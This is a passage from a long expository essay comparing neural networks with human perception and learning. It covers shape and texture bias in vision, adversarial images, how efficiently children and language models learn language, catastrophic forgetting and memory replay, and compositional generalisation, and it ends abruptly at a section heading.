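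*Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that models of animal brains must represent muscles and the forces they produce, as well as the positions of the limbs. It describes a recently dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock, driven by the swirling water and the springiness of its own body. A model trained on videos of swimming trout might learn to predict such movements but represent them all as produced by the brain.

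It is less obvious that a model of object recognition needs a body, since people can name a picture that appears too briefly for them to move their eyes. But the usual experiments favour networks without bodies because they limit eye movements. In the MEG recordings used for the DINOv3 comparison, participants looked at one point while each picture appeared for a second and a half. Outside the laboratory, people move their eyes several times a second, and each movement determines what the visual cortex receives next.

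## Recognising objects by shape and by texture

Comparing a network's behaviour with people's is another way to check whether it sees as they do. An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a system that relies on either one will identify nearly every cat correctly, and its accuracy won't show which cue it uses. Experimenters find out by using pictures in which the two cues conflict or one is missing.

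### A cat with an elephant's skin

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One shows a cat with an elephant's cracked grey skin. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes others, including a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces.

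People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. The shape bias is the number of shape answers as a percentage of all shape and texture answers. It was 96% for people, 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16, although all four of these convolutional networks recognised ordinary photographs well.

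Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The same network design could therefore learn to use shape, but texture was easier to use for identifying objects in ordinary training pictures.

Shape bias is the percentage of a system's shape and texture answers that match the shape, so it doesn't show how well the system recognises either. A system that gives 30 shape answers and 10 texture answers for 100 pictures has a shape bias of 75%. So does one that gives 60 and 20, though it recognises twice as many shapes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports that when only an object's outer contour indicated its shape, five leading networks were right by shape in 35% of trials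 and by texture in 27%, a slight preference for shape. People were right by shape in 87%. The experimenters told people which cue to use and gave the networks no such instruction, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if all the networks' texture answers had been correct shape answers instead, they would have been right by shape in only 61% of trials. The networks' main weakness was therefore in recognising shapes, rather than in preferring textures.

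Tom Burgert and colleagues go further in a 2025 study, arguing that these networks are not biased towards texture. According to the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, they object to inferring what a network relies on from which of two cues it prefers in a hybrid picture, as cue-conflict tests do. They instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much recognition suffered. In this test, convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear, rather than on texture.

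Earlier experiments with silhouettes fit this account. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* describes how Baker and colleagues took silhouettes that networks classified correctly and added tiny serrations along the edges. The networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people were unaffected. When the researchers instead scrambled the overall shape but kept the local edges, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. "Texture bias" is a slightly misleading name for the difference, because these networks did use pieces of outline, but not the arrangement of the pieces.

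### Silhouettes and 200 networks

A study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, published in *iScience* on September 17, 2026, tested overall shape much more widely. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. Others were filled with many small objects, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual outline. They compared people with more than 200 networks of varied design and training. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

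Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that the study treats the problem as structural rather than as a shortage of data or scale. Yet Voss also reports that the leading hypothesis is that the problem comes from training on huge collections of images in which texture and label go together, and that possible remedies include synthetic training images. A survey of existing networks can show that a weakness is widespread, but not that it would survive a different kind of training. Voss gives the number and variety of the networks but doesn't name them, so the result should not be extended to the large multimodal models of late 2026, which handle both images and text.

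Other evidence suggests that scale does help. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to recognise everyday objects, such as bananas and shovels, from broken outlines. The team reported in 2025 that most of the networks barely did better than guessing, while those trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance.

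Large models have also narrowed the gap on cue-conflict images. In 2023, a Google transformer with 22 billion weights reached a shape bias of 87%. The same year, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned Imagen, a Google network that generates pictures from text, into a classifier. They added noise to a picture and tested which label best helped Imagen to remove it. Its shape bias was 99%, slightly above the human figure. Models that answer questions about pictures had a lower shape bias when Gavrikov and colleagues tested them in 2024. Changing only the wording of the question could move one model's shape bias from 49% to 72%.

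Ali Kayyam of the chip company BrainChip still argues, in *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026), that purely feedforward convolutional networks will remain biased towards texture whatever their training data, and that only new designs can change this. The retrained ResNet-50 counts against this claim, because it was such a network and reached a shape bias of 81%. Design could still affect shape bias, but the models with the most human-like bias differ from ResNet-50 in size and training data as well as design, so their results don't show which difference mattered.

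### Failing on the same pictures

Errors can show that a person and a network use different strategies, even when shape and texture don't conflict. Suppose each recognises 80 of 100 blurred pictures. If both find the same pictures hard, they should fail on the same ones. Some of their errors would overlap by chance, so a measure called error consistency corrects for this.

If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would match on 68%. Error consistency, written κ, is the amount of matching beyond this, as a share of the most there could be:

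κ = (observed matching − expected matching) / (1 − expected matching)

Suppose they fail together on 12 pictures and each fails alone on another 8, which leaves 72 that both get right. They match on 84 pictures, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. With each still 80% accurate, κ falls to zero if they fail together on only 4 pictures, and to −0.25 if they never fail on the same picture.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced the measure in 2020 and found that convolutional networks of different designs agreed closely with one another, but agreed with people little more than chance would predict. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, repeated the comparison with newer models and controlled more carefully for how hard the pictures were to recognise. People make too few errors on clear pictures for a useful comparison, and they can only guess at severely distorted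 ones. The researchers therefore ranked 65 conditions, such as different degrees of blurring or loss of contrast, by how much each reduced human accuracy.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, were the most consistently similar to people. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. The models did better on a measure of how often a model and a person choose the same wrong label for pictures they both get wrong. Several models came close to the human level on this measure when the distortions were mild. A model can therefore fail on different pictures from a person but still make human-like mistakes on the pictures they both get wrong.

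Mistakes can also be more common in one direction than the other. A network may label many breeds of dog as Labradors but rarely mistake a Labrador for another breed. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measured this imbalance for the 120 possible pairs among 16 categories. On average, people showed an imbalance in 85 of the pairs and networks in 64, but the imbalances averaged 14 percentage points in networks and only 4 in people. The networks' wrong answers were concentrated in a few categories, while people's were spread across many.

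Training on distorted pictures made the networks' errors less lopsided overall, but they were still more lopsided than people's. Part of this difference may arise because the human figures seem to pool several people's answers. If each person tends to make different errors, pooling would spread them out.

### Sorting by meaning and by appearance

Naming an object uses only some of what a person or a network encodes about it. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) studied similarity instead, using a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Given an orange, a basketball and a banana, someone judging by meaning picks the basketball, while someone judging by appearance picks the banana.

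The researchers used 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictures, drawn from pictures of 1,854 objects. They worked out the choices of VGG-16, one of the networks from the cue-conflict test, from its activity just before the output layer. For each pair of pictures, they multiplied each unit's outputs for the two pictures and added up the products. The pair with the highest total counted as the most similar, and the third picture was the odd one out.

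They then looked for a small set of dimensions that could predict the choices, with each object scoring zero or more on each dimension. Predicting people's choices took 68 dimensions, and predicting the network's took 70. Two raters judged whether each dimension concerned meaning, such as being food, or appearance, such as being green. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning. The network had many more that concerned appearance or mixed the two, as did four other networks. VGG-16 also had dimensions for round, boxy and tube-shaped things, so it encoded some shape even though it usually classified cue-conflict images by texture.

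Some of the human preference for meaning probably comes from language and culture rather than from the way a primate's visual system works. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, discusses experiments in which monkeys learned to sort pictures by a rule and then applied it to new ones. The monkeys managed many rules, such as living things versus objects, but failed with categories that depend on human culture. Their behaviour was closer to that of networks trained only on images than to that of people. VGG-16 learned from photographs and category labels, while the people in the odd-one-out task could draw on everything they knew about oranges.

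### Pictures altered to mislead

Image networks make their most striking errors on adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker can find these alterations by continuing backpropagation past the first layer of weights to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error.

Tiny changes can fool a network because a picture has so many pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a unit receives all of them through weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the unit's total adds 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Changing each by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the total by only about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. This is why a network can cope with random noise and yet fail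 with a much fainter pattern designed to fool it. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 58% confidence. The network then labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99% confidence, though the two versions looked the same to people.

Image changes designed to fool networks can also influence people, though less. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that such changes could affect people's answers when a picture appeared for less than a tenth of a second. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two copies of a picture, such as one of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. One copy had been altered to make networks classify it as a cat, and the other to make them classify it as a truck. People chose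 the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Because both copies had been altered, general damage to the picture can't explain the preference. Networks and people must be sensitive to some of the same faint patterns. But the effect is much weaker in people. When forced to choose between two pictures of a vase, they choose one slightly more often and still see a vase, while a network may classify the vase as a cat with near certainty.

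### Do the networks explain human vision?

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reviewed much of this evidence in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). They argued that the case for networks as models of human vision rests on predicting responses to collections of images, which is weak evidence because shape, texture and colour vary together in a typical collection. A network that uses texture can therefore predict the responses of a brain that uses shape, since furry things tend to have four legs. Psychologists avoid this problem by changing one property at a time. Bowers and colleagues wrote that networks tested on such experiments accounted for almost none of the findings.

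The journal published the article with replies from many other researchers. Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of some networks doesn't count against the rest. This is fair, but it also means the success of one network gives little support to the approach as a whole. DiCarlo and colleagues stressed that a useful theory must make predictions for any image, which most psychological theories can't do. They wanted the psychological findings added to shared tests of models. Hermann and colleagues blamed the training, since human vision didn't develop to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

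Later work supports Bowers and colleagues' view that prediction is a weak test of a model. The reverse test revealed network activity that has no apparent counterpart in the brain and that could not be seen in ordinary encoding scores. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well but performed differently when researchers used them to design images to control the firing of monkeys' neurons. Greater accuracy no longer guarantees a better model either. Across three sets of neural and behavioural data, the newest networks with human-level accuracy have become worse models of primate vision.

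A network's score for object recognition may also be a poor guide to how well it captures the rest of vision. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, examined 12 older networks using 5,640 photographs of textures that people had labelled with words such as "striped" or "bumpy". For each network, they grouped the photographs by which of its features tended to occur together, then measured how well the groups matched the labels. The match was not significantly correlated (−0.13) with Brain-Score, a benchmark that combines encoding scores with tests of behaviour. With only 12 networks, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relation.

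Networks trained to recognise objects show some effects known from human vision, so the claim that they account for almost none of the psychological findings was too strong. They show the Thatcher effect, for example, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when upright but almost normal when the whole picture is inverted. The same networks lacked other effects, including some that involve partly hidden objects and three-dimensional shape. Researchers keep finding new failures. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reports that primate brains shift their spatial coordinates during an optical illusion but vision networks do not.

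Later work on three-dimensional shape supports the reply from Hermann and colleagues. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested networks trained on sequences of images from different viewpoints, together with information about the viewer's movement. These networks were the first models to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. Their training was closer to the experience of an animal walking around an object than to sorting single photographs.

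## Learning from little experience and without forgetting

Networks reached human accuracy on three-dimensional shape after training on a different kind of experience. In language, the obvious difference between networks and children is the amount of experience. A child begins to speak in sentences after hearing tens of millions of words, while a language model may train on more text than ten thousand people encounter in their lives. Children also keep learning new words without losing old ones, whereas a network that trains on something new can lose much of what it had learned.

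### Counting the words

The densest record of what small children hear comes from the First 1,000 Days project at Princeton University, which put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recordings from eight of the homes contain between 6 and 27 million words spoken near the child. One child, called Coral in the paper, heard about 10 million words a year. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, says that toddlers start forming sentences after 10 to 30 million words. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026) gives a rough range of 100 million to a billion words for an adult.

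Meta trained the two Llama 4 models on about 62 trillion tokens in total, an average of 31 trillion each. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 23 trillion words per model. That is 23,000 to 230,000 times as many words as an adult has encountered, and 800,000 to 2.3 million times as many as a toddler has heard.

Even these wide ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. The recordings include talk between adults that the child may have ignored, and the models' text includes program code and many languages. More seriously, the two learners acquire different abilities, since a model trained on 23 trillion words can answer questions about contract law, while a toddler can make simple requests. The ratio also reflects how much text a developer chose to use, which may be far more than a network needs to learn one language.

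Reports in August 2026 that babies still learn language far more efficiently than AI don't settle this question. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) relays interviews from MIT Technology Review, including one with Frank, rather than a new experiment. One of Frank's remarks does suggest an experiment. He said that if you train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid".

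### Networks on a child's ration

Researchers have been running that sort of experiment since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition. In its main tracks, entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Under the 2026 rules, set out in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), a model may go through its text about ten times. The organisers introduced this limit in 2025, after finding that teams with more computing power gained an advantage from extra passes.

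One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are lost" and "The keys to the cabinet is lost". A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores about 50%. Individual people agree with the answer key about 89% of the time.

Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters can do quite well on this test. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models limited to 100 million words of training text did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. But all the models fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tests that ask, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The paper also cites work in which models of this size were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules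 of conversation.

In the 2025 competition, no entry trained on 100 million words beat the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline and which averaged 43.5 across all the tests. But with 10 million words, two entries raised the best average from 37.4 to 42.3, close to the best result with ten times as much text. That average includes measures of how human-like a model is, such as whether people read more slowly the words to which it assigns low probability. On the language tests alone, models trained on 100 million words still had a clear advantage, with a best score of 63.0 against 58.3.

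The 2026 round added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%. The model that Edman and Fraser (2026) describe in *Qwenfant* led the multilingual track when it was submitted, scoring 11 points above their baseline. Part of the gain came from using a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. This technique is useful, but the resulting text depends partly on a model trained on far more language than any child encounters.

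Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, raise this kind of objection to the whole enterprise. Only about 10% of the text behind the winning entry of the second challenge came from conversations with children, and the winner of the 10-million-word track in the third used none. Training on text closer to what children hear has helped some models and made others worse. Putting simple sentences before complicated ones, roughly the order in which children hear them, has not consistently helped either. Bazin and colleagues take these results as a sign that language models and infants learn syntax in different ways.

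That seems right, but the results still bear on an older dispute. Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is compatible with endless grammars, so children must be born with constraints that guide them to the right one. BabyLM models have no built-in grammar, yet they learn a good deal of one. Frank's nonsense generator is consistent with this, because recognising the better of two sentences is much easier than producing a sensible one.

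### One child's camera and eight children's homes

A BabyLM model does not learn what words refer to. Vong and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by training a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1% of the child's waking hours, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* notes, and contained about 250,000 words of speech, counting repeats. The network was generic, and Vong told the Washington Post that nothing built into it gave it clues about how language works, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*.

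The network turned each video frame into one list of numbers and each transcribed utterance into another. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike if they didn't. If someone often says "ball" when a ball is in view, the list for "ball" gradually becomes more like the lists for frames that show balls. Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's world, and it picked the right frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, got 67%. On photographs of objects the child had never seen, against plain backgrounds, the child-trained network's score dropped to 35%.

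A network can link some words to things from a tiny sample of one childhood, though the links don't carry over well to new examples. The network also learned from transcripts that had already divided the speech into words, while babies have to find the words in speech that has no gaps where the spaces would be.

Raviv and colleagues removed that help by training a separate network on sound for each of the eight children they studied, day by day, in the order the child had heard it. One part of the network learned to sort the sound into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. The researchers tested each network on speech from the week after its training so far, and counted a word as learned once the network had predicted its sounds correctly at least 15 times. They compared the network's vocabulary with monthly checklists on which parents marked the words their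 child understood. On average, the network reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the child.

The match is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers tuned three settings of the network separately for each child, including its learning speed, so part of the agreement in timing comes from the tuning. They also replaced the household noise with clean, computer-generated speech made from the transcripts. And the study measured different things in the children and the network. A parent ticks "cup" when the child seems to know what a cup is, while the network only had to predict how "cup" would sound.

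When the network heard only 30% of Coral's daily speech, it learned 80 of the 649 words on the checklist, and with 10% it learned none. It also struggled when it heard everything only once. It needed to hear its material 25 to 30 times, which it did by replaying earlier speech at the end of each day. This turns Coral's 10 million words a year into 250 million or more. Bazin and colleagues object that BabyLM's organisers never justified their assumption that children relearn from remembered speech. The Princeton result doesn't justify it either, because it doesn't show whether infants need the repetition that this network needed. The network also replayed exact recordings, which infants don't have.

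The study appeared in *Science* in November 2026. The team plans to add gestures and facial expressions next, according to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026).

### Does evolution count as training?

One reply to these comparisons is that a child doesn't start from nothing. "Humans are intelligent from the start," the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*. If evolution did the early part of the training, a fair comparison of how much experience children and networks need would have to include it.

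Whatever we inherit from evolution has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The smaller Llama 4 model has 109 billion weights, which take up 218 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 300 times the size of the genome. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a full wiring diagram of the brain, listing the target of each of 100 trillion synapses, would take about 450 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the genome.

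The genome therefore can't hold anything like a trained network's weights, a limit the neuroscientist Anthony Zador has called the genomic bottleneck. It has to hold rules for growing a brain. But a short rule can save a great deal of learning. For example, one line of code can make a convolutional network reuse its weights across an image. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated that an English speaker learns about 1.5 megabytes of information about the language in total, nearly all of it about words rather than syntax. The genome's 750 megabytes has room for some help with grammar.

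The genome can't contain any particular language, since a baby born in Seoul and brought up in Lyon learns French. Evolution is more like choosing a network's design and starting weights than like training it on trillions of words. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to imitate this by first training a network on many small artificial languages, chosen so that its weights would come to favour certain kinds of pattern. The network then learned new artificial languages from a handful of examples, but on several million words of English from conversations with children, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a BabyLM entry that took a similar approach, training on structural data before any language. A good starting point clearly helps, but nobody has yet built one that closes more than a small part of the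 gap.

### Sight, touch and curiosity

Another reply is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. By one estimate, each human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so two eyes would have sent some 140 terabytes. At about four bytes per token, 31 trillion tokens come to 124 terabytes, so by this measure the gap disappears.

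This explanation is hard to believe, however, because most of those bits repeat what the eye sent a moment earlier, and children who are born blind learn to talk at close to the usual age. Adding pictures hasn't helped much in the BabyLM Challenge either, where no competition entry trained on images and text has beaten the organisers' baselines. That evidence is thin, since the image track drew only one entry in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues also mention a workshop paper whose models did beat the baselines, and which attributed the poor results partly to the form in which entrants received the pictures.

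The psychologist Caroline Rowland puts more weight on what children do. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, she says that children seek out experiences, by crawling towards a new toy or pointing at something interesting, and adapt their learning in response. A child who points at a dog and hears "dog" has picked the moment when the word is most useful. This version of the reply is more promising because it concerns the quality of the data. In *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language*, Agarwal (2026) reports that a virtual robot learned language twice as fast when its designers gave it curiosity. That helps, but the gap between networks and children is a factor of many thousands.

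### Learning without changing any weights

The strongest reply in defense of networks is that a trained language model can learn from very little. A model given the lines "flib 3 = 7", "flib 5 = 11", "flib 10 = 21" and "flib 6 =" will probably infer that "flib" means doubling and adding one, and answer 13. This is called in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its input without any change to its weights.

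Part of the mechanism is fairly simple. If a text has mentioned "Dr Okonkwo" and "Dr" comes up again, some attention patterns, called induction heads, use what followed "Dr" last time to make "Okonkwo" more probable. More abstract versions could also continue patterns, not just names.

The most impressive early case involved Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in its prompt. The model then translated between English and Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Later that year, Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all of the benefit in such tests came from the example sentences rather than the grammar's explanations.

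Networks therefore don't always need enormous amounts of data to learn something new, but they acquire the ability to learn from little data through heavy training. Charpentier and colleagues couldn't get robust in-context learning from models trained on child-sized amounts of text, and they cite a finding that induction heads develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The proper human comparison for the Kalamang result is an adult with a textbook, who also brings decades of experience. By that comparison, the gap between networks and people was already small in 2024, though it remains very large for learning a first language.

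In-context learning is also temporary: a model loses the Kalamang it learned once the input is gone. Several models in 2025 could accept a million tokens at a time, which is about 750,000 words, fewer than Coral heard in four weeks. To keep more than that, either the model's weights have to change or it needs somewhere else to store the information.

### Two weights and two tasks

Changing the weights brings its own problem, which is visible in a network with two of them. The output is

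y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to give 1 for the input (1, 0), and task B is to give 3 for the input (1, 1). Suppose the network has learned A with the weights (1, 0). On task B it gives 1, which is 2 too low. Both inputs are 1, so the training rule raises both weights equally, to (2, 1). The network now gives 3 for B, but it gives 2 instead of 1 for A, so learning B has made it forget A.

The forgetting was avoidable, because the weights (1, 2) solve both tasks. Any two weights that add up to 3 solve task B, and training moved the weights to the nearest such pair. Nothing in the examples for B required w₁ to stay the same.

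Mixing the tasks provides that reason. If training starts from (2, 1) and corrects each task fully in turn, task A first brings w₁ back to 1, giving (1, 1). The output for task B is now 1 too low, so each weight rises by a half, to (1.5, 1.5), and correcting task A then returns w₁ to 1. After successive corrections on task A, w₂ is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the weights approach (1, 2).

McCloskey and Cohen named the problem catastrophic interference in 1989. They trained a network on sums with a one in them, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums with a two. The network lost most of the first set almost at once. New learning interferes with people's memories too, but less severely. In a 1959 experiment, people who learned a list of word pairs and then new partners for the same words could still recall about half of the first list.

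### A fast memory and a slow one

A brain can't repeat all its past experience every time it learns a name. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that it solves the problem with two memory systems. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, stores an event after a single exposure, while the cortex learns slowly, changing a little with each exposure. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays stored events to the cortex, mixed in with older knowledge, so the cortex gets the equivalent of mixed training on A and B.

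The division makes sense because the two jobs have conflicting requirements. Tasks A and B interfere because both use w₁. The hippocampus keeps events apart by giving each its own small set of active neurons, with little overlap. If A and B used entirely separate weights, learning one could not spoil the other, but it could not help with the other either. A memory like that would learn nothing about cups in general from a hundred cups. The cortex needs the overlap to generalise, so it has to learn slowly.

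Much of the evidence for two systems comes from patients. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, known for decades as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he remembered his childhood. He also got better over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember ever having tried it.

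The evidence for replay comes mostly from rats. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) reported that hippocampal neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. To test whether replay matters for learning, Girardeau and colleagues (2009) used small electrical pulses to interrupt the brief ripples of activity that accompany it. Rats with interrupted ripples were slower to learn where food was than rats that got the same number of pulses at other times. The experiment shows that something in the ripples helps with memory, but not that it works by mixing old knowledge with new.

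The cortex can also learn quickly. Tse and colleagues (2007) spent weeks teaching rats which flavours went with which places in an arena. After that, the rats could learn a new flavour-place pair in one trial, and two days later they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember it. The cortex seems to store new knowledge quickly when it fits what the animal already knows. Similarly, in the two-weight network, a third task that the weights (1, 2) already solve would require no change to them.

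### Teaching a network one thing after another

Ordinary training avoids forgetting by shuffling all the data together, which works only if all the data are available at the start. In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) lists difficulty in building up knowledge gradually as one of the main limits of standard deep learning, and offline replay as one of the ideas worth taking from the brain.

Replay already works well for language models when the developer still has the old text. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that mixing some old text into the new, with suitable learning rates, matched retraining from scratch on everything while using a fraction of the compute. The networks of Raviv and colleagues (2026), which learned in strict order, also relied on replay.

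Another approach, from Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), estimates how much each weight contributed to earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change. In the two-weight example, task A depends only on w₁. If w₁ stays at 1, training on B changes only w₂, and the weights go straight to (1, 2). The method becomes less effective as more weights become important to earlier tasks, because fewer are left that can change freely for new ones.

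Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduced this forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their language model had a very large bank of memory slots and used only a few for any one input. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used heavily and that ordinary text used little. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they changed all the weights. Storing new facts in a few slots resembles the way the hippocampus uses small, separate sets of neurons for different memories.

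Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that language models forgot less when they learned a new task by trial and error than when they learned it by copying correct answers. A model learning by trial and error starts from answers it already tends to give, so it usually reaches a solution close to its old behaviour.

These methods greatly reduce catastrophic forgetting, but no one has yet shown that they let a single network keep learning for years, across everything it encounters, as a person does.

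### Notes in place of memory

Developers of AI agents have mostly worked around the problem. An agent, a language model that carries out long tasks by using software, can write notes to a file and search them later. These notes do much of what the hippocampus does in the 1995 theory. They store a fact after one exposure, and a new note can't damage an old one.

An agent that keeps notes in files still lacks the slow half of learning, in which repeated experience gradually changes the weights. A fact in a file affects the agent only when a search finds it and the model reads it again, and rereading it doesn't change the weights, however often it happens. The agent is in nearly the opposite position to the amnesic patient H.M., who could acquire a skill without remembering the practice. It can look up every practice session, but it can improve at the task only as far as its notes allow.

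How much fixed weights limit an agent depends on the task. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved each program that worked and reused it on similar problems, so it gained lasting skills without changing its weights. An agent can do the same with anything it can write down as a program or a clear instruction. A feel for which mathematical approach looks promising, or for when a customer is about to lose patience, is harder to write down. Such lessons enter the weights when a developer trains the next model partly on records of earlier work, which happens months later and for every copy at once.

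## Combining known parts and working out new rules

People can combine a new word with words they already know as soon as they learn it. Someone who learns that "to florp" means to hop backwards can follow "florp twice, then sit down". This ability to handle new combinations of known parts is called compositional generalisation. According to a famous argument from 1988, neural networks cannot explain this ability unless they work as symbol systems, and researchers have been testing networks for it since.

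### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. They noted that, unlike a native speaker, a tourist who learns a language from a phrase book could memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

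They explained this by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, consist of symbols in a particular arrangement. The two thoughts about John and Mary have the same parts, so anyone who has the parts and the rule for arranging them can think both. Reasoning can then depend on the arrangement alone. For example, one rule derives Q from any thought of the form "P and Q", whatever P and Q stand for.

A simple network has trouble telling the thought that John loves Mary from the thought that Mary loves John. If it has one unit each for John, Mary and loving, both thoughts switch on the same three units. Separate units for each person as doer and as receiver would fix this case, but the network still couldn't tell "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Both switch on the units for John and Bill as doers, Mary and Sally as receivers, and the two verbs.

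With 1,000 people and 100 verbs, a network with a unit for every complete combination would need 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million units, while a symbol system needs 1,100 symbols and a rule. And because each combination would have its own unit, learning that John loves Mary would not help the network represent that Mary loves John.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be set up to run a symbol system, but argued that the symbols then explain the thinking and the network only implements them. Millière and Buckner describe this as a dilemma for connectionists, whose networks either fail to be systematic or succeed by implementing the rival theory.

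### Replies and a small experiment

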